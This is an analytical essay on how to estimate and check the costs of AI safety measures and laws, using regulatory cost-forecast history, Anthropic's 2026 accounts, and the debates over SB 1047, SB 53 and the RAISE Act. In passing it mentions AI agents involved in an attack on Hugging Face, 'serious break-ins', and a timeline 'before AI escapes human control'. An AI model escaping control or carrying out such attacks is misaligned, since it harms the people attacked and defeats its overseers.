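A developer that has released 20 models without a catastrophe might conclude that more caution would have prevented nothing. But 20 is a small number. If every release has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the releases are independent, the chance that all 20 go well is (1 − p)^20. The highest risk compatible with this record at 95 percent confidence is the one that would leave only a 5 percent chance of it:

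(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Even if each release had a 14 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, one developer in 20 would have a clean record after 20 releases. A clean record is also consistent with a much lower risk, or with none.

| Releases without a catastrophe | Highest compatible risk per release |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and a month of extra testing would halve the risk. The expected saving from the testing, based on 20 clean releases, is between zero and about $700 million per release. The month of testing in the first section's example cost $92 million before counting any benefits, so 20 clean releases aren't enough to tell whether it would be worth the money.

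The calculation also understates the risk if newer models are more dangerous. If only the last five releases resemble the next one, the limit rises from 14 to 45 percent. Releases may also not be independent, because models that share a safeguard can all be safe until someone discovers how to defeat it. And if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so a clean record is weak evidence that such a catastrophe is unlikely.

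Near misses provide more information because they are more common:

risk per release = near misses per release × share of near misses that become catastrophes

If 20 releases lead to four serious break-ins, and one such break-in in 50 would become a catastrophe, the risk is 0.4 percent per release. The one-in-50 figure is invented for this example, and nobody has measured the real one. The count of such near misses also depends on how hard developers look for them. Forlini reports that Anthropic found three cases of its own only when it checked its records after the attack on Hugging Face.

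### What researchers can still learn

An analyst who can't estimate a cost may still be able to set limits on it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) does this for Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. If six more generations of models remain before AI escapes human control, and nobody makes any progress during the waits, the total delay is 84 days. Research would continue during the waits, however, and the simulation by Gould and Bostock puts the delay to superintelligence at 37 days. The 84 days are an upper limit only if there are no more than six waits. Häggström, who considers the waiting period hopelessly inadequate, thinks six may be an overestimate.

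Developers' choices can also put upper or lower limits on the estimated cost. If a government offers $20 million to any developer that adopts a measure, a developer that refuses presumably expects to lose more than that, and one that accepts expects to lose less. This holds only if the developer understands the measure and has no other reason to refuse, such as fear of setting a precedent.

Pilot trials produce direct evidence, but they need a comparison group. Anthropic calls its waiting period an experiment, and Lifland welcomes it as practice. It can show whether staff are able to follow such a rule, but not how fast research would have gone without it. Anthropic can't find out by giving the new model to half its teams, because that would break the rule. Results from a short wait also may not scale up. Gould and Bostock's figure for a 14-day wait is a 37-day delay. Scaling that in proportion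 predicts a 159-day delay from a 60-day wait, but their simulation gives 126 days.

Randomised trials suit measures that a developer can apply to only some customers or teams, such as a stricter filter, but they need enough participants. Suppose a company tests a monitoring rule on research teams whose output typically differs from the average by 30 percent. With 20 teams in each group, the standard error of the difference is 30 × √(2/20), or about 9.5 percent. The trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of output about 2.8 times that size, or 27 percent. With 200 teams in each group, it would have the same chance of detecting a loss of about 8 percent. The rule must also not help or burden the teams in the comparison group, which is difficult to ensure in a company where everyone uses the same code. If only willing teams or companies take part, the results may not hold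 for the rest, as Allcott found with utilities.

When developers adopt a measure at different times, researchers can compare the early adopters with those that haven't adopted it yet. If sales grow by 10 percent at the early adopters and by 16 percent at the others, the measure seems to have reduced growth by 6 percentage points. This estimate is right only if both groups would otherwise have grown equally fast and the later adopters weren't already preparing for the measure. It also overstates the loss if customers moved from the early adopters to the others, because each move lowers one group's growth and raises the other's.

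Dates set by law are better for estimating a measure's cost than dates chosen by companies, which may wait until the measure costs them little. Lotz reports that Amodei wants a federal AI law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Researchers could then compare states to estimate the cost of rules about filters or sales. They would learn much less about the cost of rules for training, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country.

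Comparing two rivals isolates the effect of a safety measure only if they differ in nothing else that matters, which is rare. When Hugging Face switched from Claude to Z.ai's model, it got a model with different abilities as well as different safeguards. Better data would let researchers adjust for some of these differences. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In its example, 4 percent of compute goes to safeguard classifiers and 64 percent to capabilities research. Researchers could then look for companies that devote similar shares of compute to research but different shares to safeguards, though differences in staff and customers would remain.

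Insurance prices, where they exist, can help estimate harm. Suppose a developer pays $2 million a year for insurance against accidents, and 40 percent of that covers the insurer's expenses and profit. The insurer then expects to pay out $1.2 million a year. If an otherwise identical developer with better monitoring pays $1.5 million, the insurer expects to pay out $900,000, so it expects the monitoring to prevent $300,000 a year in claims.

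This works only if the insurer can judge the risk, competition keeps its prices close to its costs, and the policy covers the kind of accident in question. The price also reflects only harm the developer would have to pay for. Forlini notes that the law is unclear on whether AI agents count as an extension of the company that runs them. The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack claims that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. If courts agree, insurance prices will include more of the harm to others, but they will still leave out most of the damage from the largest catastrophes, because policies have limits and an insurer can't pay more than it has.

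## Have past predictions of what safety rules would cost come true?

Governments have predicted the cost of environmental and workplace safety rules for decades, and researchers have checked some of those predictions. They compare an ex ante estimate, made before a rule takes effect, with an ex post estimate, made after the rule has been in force for some time. Government agencies have overestimated costs more often than they have underestimated them, but they have made large errors in both directions. Very little of the evidence is about rules that make companies wait.

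### Total cost and unit cost

A cost figure calculated after a rule takes effect is still partly an estimate, because it too depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the rule. Researchers also need to check what the rule achieved, since a rule can cost less than expected because it achieved less.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) show this with an invented rule in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. An agency expects 100 plants to cut their pollution from 100 units a day to 25, at a cost of $200,000 per plant. The table compares this forecast with four possible outcomes.

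| | Forecast | Cheaper equipment | More plants | Cleaner plants | Several errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 200 |
| Pollution per plant before the rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Pollution per plant after the rule | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million | $20 million |
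| Cost per unit of pollution removed | $2,667 | $1,333 | $2,667 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

In the last column, the agency's forecast of the total cost is exactly right. But each plant paid half as much as the agency expected, and each unit of pollution cost 50 percent more to remove than expected.

A government consultant predicted that three steel companies would spend about $91 million to comply with a 1976 rule on fumes from coke ovens, but they spent $5 million to $7 million. A major reason was that they did not fully comply, so their workers also got less protection. If developers only partly complied with an AI law, their spending would likewise understate the cost of full compliance.

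### The record of 28 rules

The version that Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) published a year later covers 28 rules, most of them from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces. They looked for rules with both a cost estimate from the agency and a detailed later study. They counted an estimate as accurate if the cost found by the later study fell within the agency's range or, where the agency gave a single figure, within 25 percent of that figure.

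The agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for 3. The other 11 estimates were about right or impossible to judge. The two federal agencies, the EPA and OSHA, did not tend to overestimate unit costs. In the 1999 version, which covers 25 rules, they overestimated unit cost for 6 rules, underestimated it for 6 and got it about right for 7. Their estimates of total cost were often too high because they expected the rules to remove more pollution than the rules did.

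When unit costs did turn out lower than predicted, companies had often found a cheaper method. OSHA's technical consultant expected a 1974 limit on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, to cost $1 billion. The industry spent $228 million to $278 million, partly because a new production process came on the market within a year. Sometimes the savings had little to do with the rule. Textile companies spent about $83 million a year on controlling cotton dust instead of the predicted $280 million, largely because foreign competition had made them modernise their factories anyway.

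Harrington and colleagues also blame the way agencies prepare their estimates. An agency may soften a rule days before issuing it without updating the cost estimate. It may also choose a high figure so that the rule holds up in court. Companies have reason to complain only when an estimate is too low, so agencies mostly correct the low ones.

Industry forecasts can be much further off. In 1994 California's air regulator predicted that low-emission technology would add $114 to the cost of a car, while the industry predicted $788. The regulator's own survey in 1998 found an added cost of $83. But a forecast can be honest and still prove too high. If protests delay a rule for several years, companies can use the time to find cheaper methods, so the original forecast might have been nearly right if the rule had taken effect immediately.

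### Later reviews

Later reviews found a weaker pattern. In its *Retrospective Study of the Costs of EPA Regulations*, EPA (2014) had trouble separating companies' spending on required pollution controls from their other investments at the time. It concluded that its four case studies were too few to generalize from.

An interim version had suggested that the EPA overestimated costs. AGC's *EPA Critiques Its Estimated Rulemaking Cost Calculations* (2012), from a trade association of building contractors, reports that, in the association's experience, the EPA consistently underestimated costs over the previous decade. Both could be right if they count different costs. People who think agencies underestimate costs often include managers' time, discouraged investment and other losses that official estimates leave out.

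Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For 10 of the rules, companies complied differently than the EPA had expected. The agency probably overestimated unit cost for four rules and underestimated it for two, at least for some of the companies affected. The studies allowed a judgment on total cost in only three cases, where two estimates were too high and one was about right. Fraas and colleagues could not say whether the EPA's estimates are generally too high or too low. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reports 34 comparisons from nine case studies and sees a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

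Overestimating the cost of most rules would not prove that agencies are biased. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, points out that most rules may be fairly cheap and a few extremely expensive. If nine rules cost $80 million each and a tenth costs $280 million, the average is $100 million. An agency that predicts $100 million for every rule would be right on average but too high for nine of the ten.

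Averaging the ratio of predicted to actual cost can mislead too. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, the best forecast is $100 million. That forecast is either twice the actual cost or two thirds of it. Those ratios average 1.33, which looks like a 33 percent overestimate.

Simpson tested whether cost forecasts for 18 rules from four countries were biased. On average, each extra dollar of predicted cost came with about 95 cents of actual cost, which is too close to a dollar to show bias in so small a sample. But individual forecasts could be far off, ranging from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much.

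### Sulphur dioxide permits

People who say that safety rules turn out cheap often cite the US programme against acid rain. From 1995, the power plants it covered had to hold a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and could buy and sell these permits. A plant that can remove a ton for less than the price of a permit gains by doing so. The permit price is therefore roughly the cost of removing one more ton.

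| Prediction or outcome | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|
| Early industry predictions | Up to 1,500 |
| Government forecast of 1990 for the first phase, from 1995 | 199–226 |
| Government forecast of 1990 for the stricter second phase, from 2000 | 564–740 |
| Forecast by the power industry's research institute, 1993 | 273 |
| Actual price in 1997 | About 75 |
| Actual price around the end of 1998 | About 150 |

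The size of the error depends on which figures an analyst compares. The highest industry prediction was 20 times the 1997 price. Harrington and colleagues cite the economist Dallas Burtraw, who thought the right comparison was between a forecast of $250 and an actual price of about $125, a factor of two. E Magazine's *Buying High, Selling Low* contrasts the low early prices with an EPA prediction of $500 to $600. That prediction is close to the forecast for the second phase, so comparing it with first-phase prices probably exaggerates the error.

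The total cost of the first phase fell within the range forecast in 1990, which was $450 million to $860 million a year. Two later studies put the cost in 1995 at $726 million and $832 million. Plants had removed more sulphur than required and saved the spare permits for later. Some had also already paid for scrubbers, the expensive equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from smoke.

Each ton of sulphur dioxide was cheaper to remove partly because of better engineering. Scrubbers removed about 95 percent of the gas instead of the expected 80 to 85 percent. Some plants could burn a mixture with 40 percent low-sulphur coal, when engineers had expected a limit of about 5 percent. But Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, attribute a substantial part of the low cost to the earlier deregulation of railways, which made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from the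 western states. Permit trading between companies helped less than the EPA had expected. According to Fraas and colleagues, companies relied more on saving permits and on shifting reductions among their own plants.

The permit price had been low, but it rose well above $1,000 in 2005, when power companies expected much stricter limits. Court decisions and new regulations later caused the market to collapse. A permit price is a good measure of a rule's cost only while companies expect the rule to stay the same.

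### Rules that cost more than predicted

The EPA expected its 2010 rule on renewable fuels to save money. It predicted that by 2022 petrol would cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol, so mixing in more ethanol would make fuel cheaper. But the two prices stayed fairly close. The EPA had also counted on large amounts of ethanol from grass and farm waste, but nobody produced it on a commercial scale.

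Fuel companies that fell short of the required amount could buy credits from others, and the price of these credits sets an upper limit on how much the rule raised fuel prices. Morgenstern reports that this limit reached 15 times the EPA's estimate in both 2013 and 2014. Speculation probably explains some of that gap, but typical credit prices also implied costs well above the estimate.

A ban can be expensive if the substitutes are poor. In 1988 the EPA estimated that banning the pesticide aldicarb would cost $135 million. It correctly predicted which substitutes potato farmers would choose but overestimated how well they would work. A plant virus spread as a result, which may have cost more than $100 million in potatoes alone, though potatoes accounted for only about 15 percent of aldicarb use. The EPA later allowed the pesticide again in some places.

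### Do reviewers pick favourable examples?

Reviewers can study only the rules for which someone has collected data, and these are not typical. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 version used permits, fees or other market incentives, which are rare among American regulations. The agencies overestimated the cost of seven of those eight. Harrington and colleagues suggested that market prices make incentive-based rules easier to study, and that economists like to study policies they helped to invent. The researchers worried that they had inadvertently selected rules whose costs were especially likely to be overestimated.

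The reviews also overlap, so they don't independently confirm each other. Simpson describes a 2005 government review that found 16 overestimates, 12 underestimates and 12 accurate estimates, but nine of that review's cases came from Harrington and colleagues. Morgenstern's group tried to study whole classes of rules to avoid picking cases, but gave up because it couldn't get the data.

Some selection may work in the other direction. If an agency drops a rule because it overestimated the cost, nobody finds out that the rule would have been cheap, because the cost of any untried measure is hard to see.

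### Cost claims about AI laws

Most public claims about the cost of AI laws are much less precise than the forecasts in these reviews. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required safety plans and outside audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August 2024, OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it would only require large developers to do the testing they had already promised. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. None of them estimated the cost in figures, and the actual cost can't be measured because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

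A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which is mainly about transparency. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold. Anthropic supported the bill and said that it formalised what leading developers already did. If so, the law adds little cost for those developers, because they were already doing most of the work. Opponents warned about the cost of following different rules in different states. The law took effect in January 2026, so its cost over a full year can't be known yet.

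Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, had several language models read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours of work it would create for one frontier developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Alex Bores, the bill's author, had argued that the vast majority of AI companies would not have to change much.

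Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign that the law's cost is unpredictable, but it could also mean that language models are bad at estimating it. In earlier work, he found that the models' estimates for other AI bills were often similar to official ones, though higher for later years. Both sets of estimates are predictions, so their similarity doesn't show that either is accurate. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, published by AEI, the think tank that also published Rinehart's article, calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable".

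The bill also changed after Rinehart's estimate. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which is closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026. One remaining difference is that developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no figure yet for its actual cost.

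The best-known estimates of what the European Union's AI Act would cost date from 2021. A study for the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost up to 17 percent of the investment in a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, used the study to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that the 17 percent applied only to companies with none of the required practices in place, and that most AI systems would not count as high-risk.

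Neither estimate covers general-purpose models such as Claude, because lawmakers added the rules for them later. The Commission published a code of practice for these models in July 2025 and said signing it would reduce developers' administrative burden. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the law and would hold back AI development in Europe. The rules have applied since August 2025, long enough to estimate their first-year cost, but it is unclear whether anyone has.

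### Paperwork and withheld models

At an assumed $150 an hour, Rinehart's range for the first year is $160,000 to $420,000. That is less than half a percent of the $100 million it takes to train the cheapest model the bill covered.

Delaying or withholding a model could cost far more than the paperwork. In the first section's example, a month of extra testing cost $92 million, more than 200 times Rinehart's highest estimate for paperwork. The bill he examined also banned the release of unreasonably risky models. If that ban had a 1 percent chance each year of delaying a model by a month, the expected loss would be $920,000 a year, about twice his highest estimate.

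So a change in one clause can matter more than all the reporting duties together. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that a planned amendment to the RAISE Act would remove the ban, but that it was unclear whether developers would still have to put "appropriate" safeguards in place. Removing a ban saves money mainly when the ban would have stopped a release, which is also when it might have prevented harm. Supporters who call an AI law cheap and opponents who call it ruinous often have different costs in mind, because the supporters are thinking of paperwork and the opponents of withheld models.

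### How far the older record applies to AI

The older record is most useful for AI rules that set a goal and let developers choose how to reach it. Power companies could meet their limits by installing scrubbers, switching to different coal or buying permits, and the cheapest mix was not what forecasters had expected. An AI rule that limits how often a safeguard may fail gives developers similar freedom. Large savings are plausible, since Anthropic sharply cut the computing overhead of its classifiers even without such a rule.

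Developers have much less room to cut the cost of a required delay. They can make up for part of a 60-day wait, but no invention will shorten it. Each day may also become more expensive. Suppose a month's delay costs $80 million in lost sales today, and a rule takes effect in two years. If the government expects sales to grow by 50 percent a year, it will predict a loss of $180 million. If sales double every year instead, the loss will be $320 million. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would grow, so they could easily underestimate the cost of a delay.

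The older studies provide almost no evidence about this kind of loss, because they mostly compare what agencies expected companies to spend on equipment and operations with what companies actually spent. According to Harrington and colleagues, official estimates leave out disrupted production, discouraged investment and slower innovation, and only sometimes include waiting time. The vinyl chloride forecast was about four times too high, but it was a forecast of spending, so it can't show whether OpenAI exaggerated when it said that SB 1047 would slow innovation.

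Withholding a model resembles the aldicarb ban more than the sulphur programme, because the cost depends on how good the next best product is. A customer who can do the same job with last year's model loses little, but a researcher who needs an ability that only the new model has may lose a great deal.

The cost of a rule also depends on how soon companies must comply. The EPA's 1988 cost forecast for phasing out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was too low partly because governments later set earlier deadlines, which forced companies to make large cuts before cheaper substitutes were ready. A new AI safeguard could likewise cost much more if a law required it next month than if developers had a year to improve it.

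Forecasts of an AI law's total cost can also be wrong because the law covers more or fewer companies than expected. If a government expects five developers to pass the $500 million threshold and ten do, the total cost will be about double the forecast, even if the forecast cost per developer is right. The higher total would not mean that protection had become more expensive, because the law would also cover twice as many developers.

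AI laws will be harder to study than the sulphur programme, because power plants report detailed data to the government and the permits had a public price. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan the later study of a rule's costs when they adopt the rule. For an AI law, this means recording developers' release schedules, staffing and use of computing power before the law takes effect. By early December 2026, New York had less than a month left to collect this data.

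## How can a developer's claim about cost be checked?

Suppose a developer tells legislators that a law delaying its next release by 90 days would cost it a full quarter's revenue. They can check the claim in seven steps:

1. Restate the claim in one unit.
2. Find the baseline.
3. Ask whether the developer loses the money for good or only receives it later.
4. Ask whether the law also covers rivals.
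5. Remove double counting.
6. Compare the claim with what happened at a developer that adopted the measure.
7. Ask for the records behind the figure.

Steps 1 to 5 need only public figures and a few stated assumptions, so legislators can take them before the developer hands over anything confidential.

### Testing the claim on Anthropic's accounts

The claim is invented, but it can be tested against Anthropic's real figures for the third quarter of 2026. The company told investors on 14 October that its revenue had reached $16.8 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. Its amended prospectus gives $16.956 billion, up 47 percent from $11.555 billion in the second quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Both quarters' accounts are unaudited.

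The developer's claim amounts to a loss of about $17 billion in revenue, not profit, or $188 million for each day of delay.

The legislators have to compare the baseline, the quarter with the new model on sale, with a quarter in which the company sells only its older models. The claim is right only if customers stop paying for the older models entirely. If they keep spending as much as in the previous quarter, the company loses at most the quarter's growth, which was $5.4 billion. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, as new customers arrived and existing ones found more uses for the older models. If new models brought in half of the growth, the delay puts $2.7 billion of revenue at risk.

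Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of the growth came from new models. If it was 25%, $1.35 billion is at risk, and if it was all of the growth, $5.4 billion is. The estimate also depends on which quarter is used. Revenue grew by $6.8 billion in the second quarter, so the same method gives $3.4 billion for that quarter. New models can also reduce revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced third-quarter growth by about $600 million. A company that releases a model late may keep its old, higher prices for longer.

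Most of the $2.7 billion would be permanently lost, because customers who pay by use provided 83 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 (Huxiu, *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股*, 2026). If a tenth of the $2.7 billion came from jobs that customers could postpone, $270 million would still come in after the launch.

The loss also depends on whether the law delays rivals too. Suppose $1.6 billion of the $2.7 billion would go to companies with newer models. If those companies also had to wait, the developer could keep most of that money as revenue from its older models.

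At an assumed profit margin of 50 percent, the developer saves 50 cents in expenses for each dollar of sales it loses, so the lost profit is $1.35 billion. To avoid double counting, it shouldn't add the rent for chips reserved for the new model or the launch team's salaries, both of which it pays with or without the delay.

| Figure | Assumption behind it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's claim | All sales stop for a quarter | $17.0 billion |
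| Growth over the previous quarter | Older models sell as well as before | $5.4 billion |
| Growth from new models | Half of all growth | $2.7 billion |
| Lost profit | 50 percent margin | $1.35 billion |

The margin could be too low. Huxiu puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at 48 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026. If all of that fell in line with sales, a 50 percent margin would be about right. But Gan reads the prospectus as showing that at most 27 percent of compute spending served paying customers, or about 13 percent of revenue. If the company saved only that part, it would lose about $2.35 billion in profit. On the other hand, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments in the third quarter, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts. A company that could rent less of this short-term capacity would save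 more on each lost sale.

The sum leaves out customers who never return. If customers who account for a tenth of the $2.7 billion stay away for another three quarters, the company loses a further $810 million in revenue, or about $400 million in profit.

It also leaves out any loss of research lead. A delay that applies only to releases needn't slow research directly, but a company that cuts its research budget by $1.35 billion, enough to rent about 51,000 chips for a year at $3 per chip-hour, could fall behind. If its revenue then stayed $2.7 billion a quarter below where it would have been, the total would reach $17 billion after a little over six quarters. The claim could therefore be right, but only if the developer expects one delay to hold back its sales for a year and a half, and legislators should ask why it expects that.

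Anthropic's second quarter is a rough point of comparison. The company kept its strongest model from the general public for about two months that spring, and its revenue still grew by about 144 percent. Revenue might have grown even faster with a full release, so the delay could have been expensive, but customers clearly kept paying for the older models.

A new company with no older models does lose all of its product's revenue for a quarter if it delays release by 90 days. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that he thought this "had real commercial consequences".

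If the claim still looks plausible, the legislators should ask for the launch schedule, the sales forecasts with and without the new model, and any contracts that depend on the launch date. Documents written before the developer heard about the law are the most useful.

### Different audiences

A developer has reasons to give different audiences different impressions of the same cost. Legislators may drop a rule that seems too expensive, so a developer that opposes the rule gains by making its cost look higher than it is. Investors pay less for a company if they expect safety measures to hurt its sales, so the developer gains by making the cost look lower to them. A developer that wants credit for restraint gains by making the cost look higher, because a larger sacrifice is more impressive. It can create any of these impressions without lying, by choosing which facts to mention.

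OpenAI argued in 2024 that California's SB 1047 would slow innovation. In August 2026 it wrote that its own new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure in either year. According to Forlini, OpenAI called its two-week pause evidence that it was "pacing model development". Forlini notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, had already committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk. The pause still delayed OpenAI's work, but it partly fulfilled that earlier commitment.

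That month Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, Axios reported. This made its approach look effective without causing much delay. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that by November the company had disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model to protect model weights from theft. The company also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth.

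Eleven days after that report, Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks and called it "very substantial". He may have meant the same delay, since he also gave the security of model weights as a reason. If so, attentive investors already knew about most of it, which is another reason not to infer much from the jump in the share price that day. Nolan reports that Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who were once its closest allies, so the announcement also had an audience beyond investors.

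Amodei gave the cost in days and staff but not in money. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety and security work from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, 100 people cost about $6 million over six weeks, though the research they would have done may be worth far more. The final length of the delay is also unknown, because Amodei said the company could extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

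Investors ask about these costs. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about AI's dangers, though another found the warnings credible.

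Under US law, investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a prospectus, so a company has good reason to mention every loss that might occur and little reason to put a figure on it. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" reach a rate of AI-driven progress defined in its safety policy. Rijo says reaching that rate could trigger extra safety rules. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which makes safety spending look more like protection than a burden. A warning that safety measures "may" affect revenue is compatible with a loss of $1 million or $10 billion, so legislators shouldn't treat it as an estimate.

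Critics disagree about which way the companies exaggerate. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's prospectus understated the company's willingness to pay for safety, but he also concluded from it that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Anthropic did slow down alone a month later, although Amodei still wants most of his plan to become law. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) questions whether spending billions on a race for the most capable models makes a good sales pitch. If a slower race also saves a developer money, the net cost of slowing down is lower than it seems.

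Legislators can convert a developer's statements into the same unit and compare them. If a company tells legislators that a 90-day delay would cost $17 billion but tells investors only that safety measures may affect growth, it should have to explain the difference.

### Can a developer afford to slow down?

Many people in the industry think competition makes large safety costs unaffordable. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. Developers have to outpace competitors to profit from that investment. They also have to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run.

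This view is worth taking seriously because, in the logit model, a company that adopts an unpopular measure alone loses customers to its rivals. It still has to pay for the chips it has promised to buy or rent. Anthropic had about $895 billion of such commitments and leases by early November, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over two decades, that is about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of its annualized third-quarter revenue. A company with commitments this large depends on growth, and a long delay could make it hard to raise more money.

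A developer that slows down alone may achieve little. A report summarised by Fudan University reached this conclusion about a pause by a single laboratory, which would fall behind its competitors technically and commercially. A lost lead may also be hard to recover once AI does much of the research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic states in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

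These arguments are much stronger for a long pause in research than for a single late release. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, more than 100 times the $1.35 billion in the example. It could afford the delay, though a small developer might not be able to. A developer that calls a measure unaffordable should therefore say how much money or how many months of lead would be too much to lose.

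The arguments also apply mainly to a developer acting alone. The report Fudan summarises proposes a pause that would start only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. A developer that cites competition to oppose a law covering all its main rivals has to show that companies outside the law would overtake it.

Some critics reject the argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, told Mills that he doesn't believe developers can scale AI safely. If he is right, a high private cost is no reason to continue scaling.

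### Discounting for past errors

Government agencies have overestimated the cost of rules more often than they have underestimated it, but legislators shouldn't lower every developer's cost estimate for that reason. Lowering an estimate makes sense if the record of past errors covers similar forecasters and the same kind of cost, and if developers have room to find cheaper methods. A forecast of what a new filter will cost to run usually meets these conditions.

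A discount for expected engineering improvements doesn't apply to a fixed delay or to a cost that the developer is already measuring, such as OpenAI's monitoring overhead. If a forecast already assumes that engineers will reduce the measure's cost, applying the discount counts the same improvement twice.

Where a discount is justified, its size should depend on how many past forecasts there are:

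corrected cost = claim × (w × r + 1 − w), where w = n ÷ (n + k)

Here *r* is the median ratio of actual to predicted cost, *n* is the number of past forecasts, and *k* is the number of forecasts needed for the record to count as much as the claim. The analyst has to choose *k*.

Suppose five earlier filters cost 40, 50, 60, 90 and 120 percent of what the developer had predicted. The median is 60 percent. If *k* is 5, then *w* is one half, and the legislators should multiply a new forecast by 0.8, which would correct $100 million to $80 million. They should also allow for a result above $100 million, because one of the five filters cost more than predicted.

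Anyone checking the claim should discount only the part that the record covers. If $70 million of the $100 million is sales lost to a fixed wait and $30 million is the running cost of a filter, the corrected total is $94 million.

A developer that expects its cost claim to be discounted by 20 percent can cancel the discount by raising the claim 25 percent. The formula therefore works much better against honest errors than against deliberate exaggeration, and legislators need better evidence to counter exaggeration.

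### Records that an outsider can check

Compute logs show when a training run stopped, how many chips it had been using and what they were used for next. If a developer claims that a pause left 10,000 chips idle and the log shows 8,000 of them running other work a day later, its claim is far too high. However, developers label their own jobs, so an auditor would need to inspect a random sample to see whether jobs labelled "safety" were safety work.

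A launch schedule is good evidence only if it was written before the dispute began. Developers could deposit their planned training and launch dates with an auditor every quarter, and the auditor could keep them secret until the models were released. This would prevent a company from inventing an earlier planned launch date after the fact, but not from routinely depositing optimistic dates. The auditor could correct for that by checking how late the company's launches usually are when no new safety measure applies.

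Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them. They mainly look for danger, but they could also see whether a finished model was waiting for safety tests or for chips. Mills reports doubts about the independence of some evaluators, who have close ties to the industry and share some of its funders. Mills also notes that the complexity of AI systems makes them extremely difficult to review in real time. That difficulty matters less for checking costs, because an evaluator can reconstruct a delay months later.

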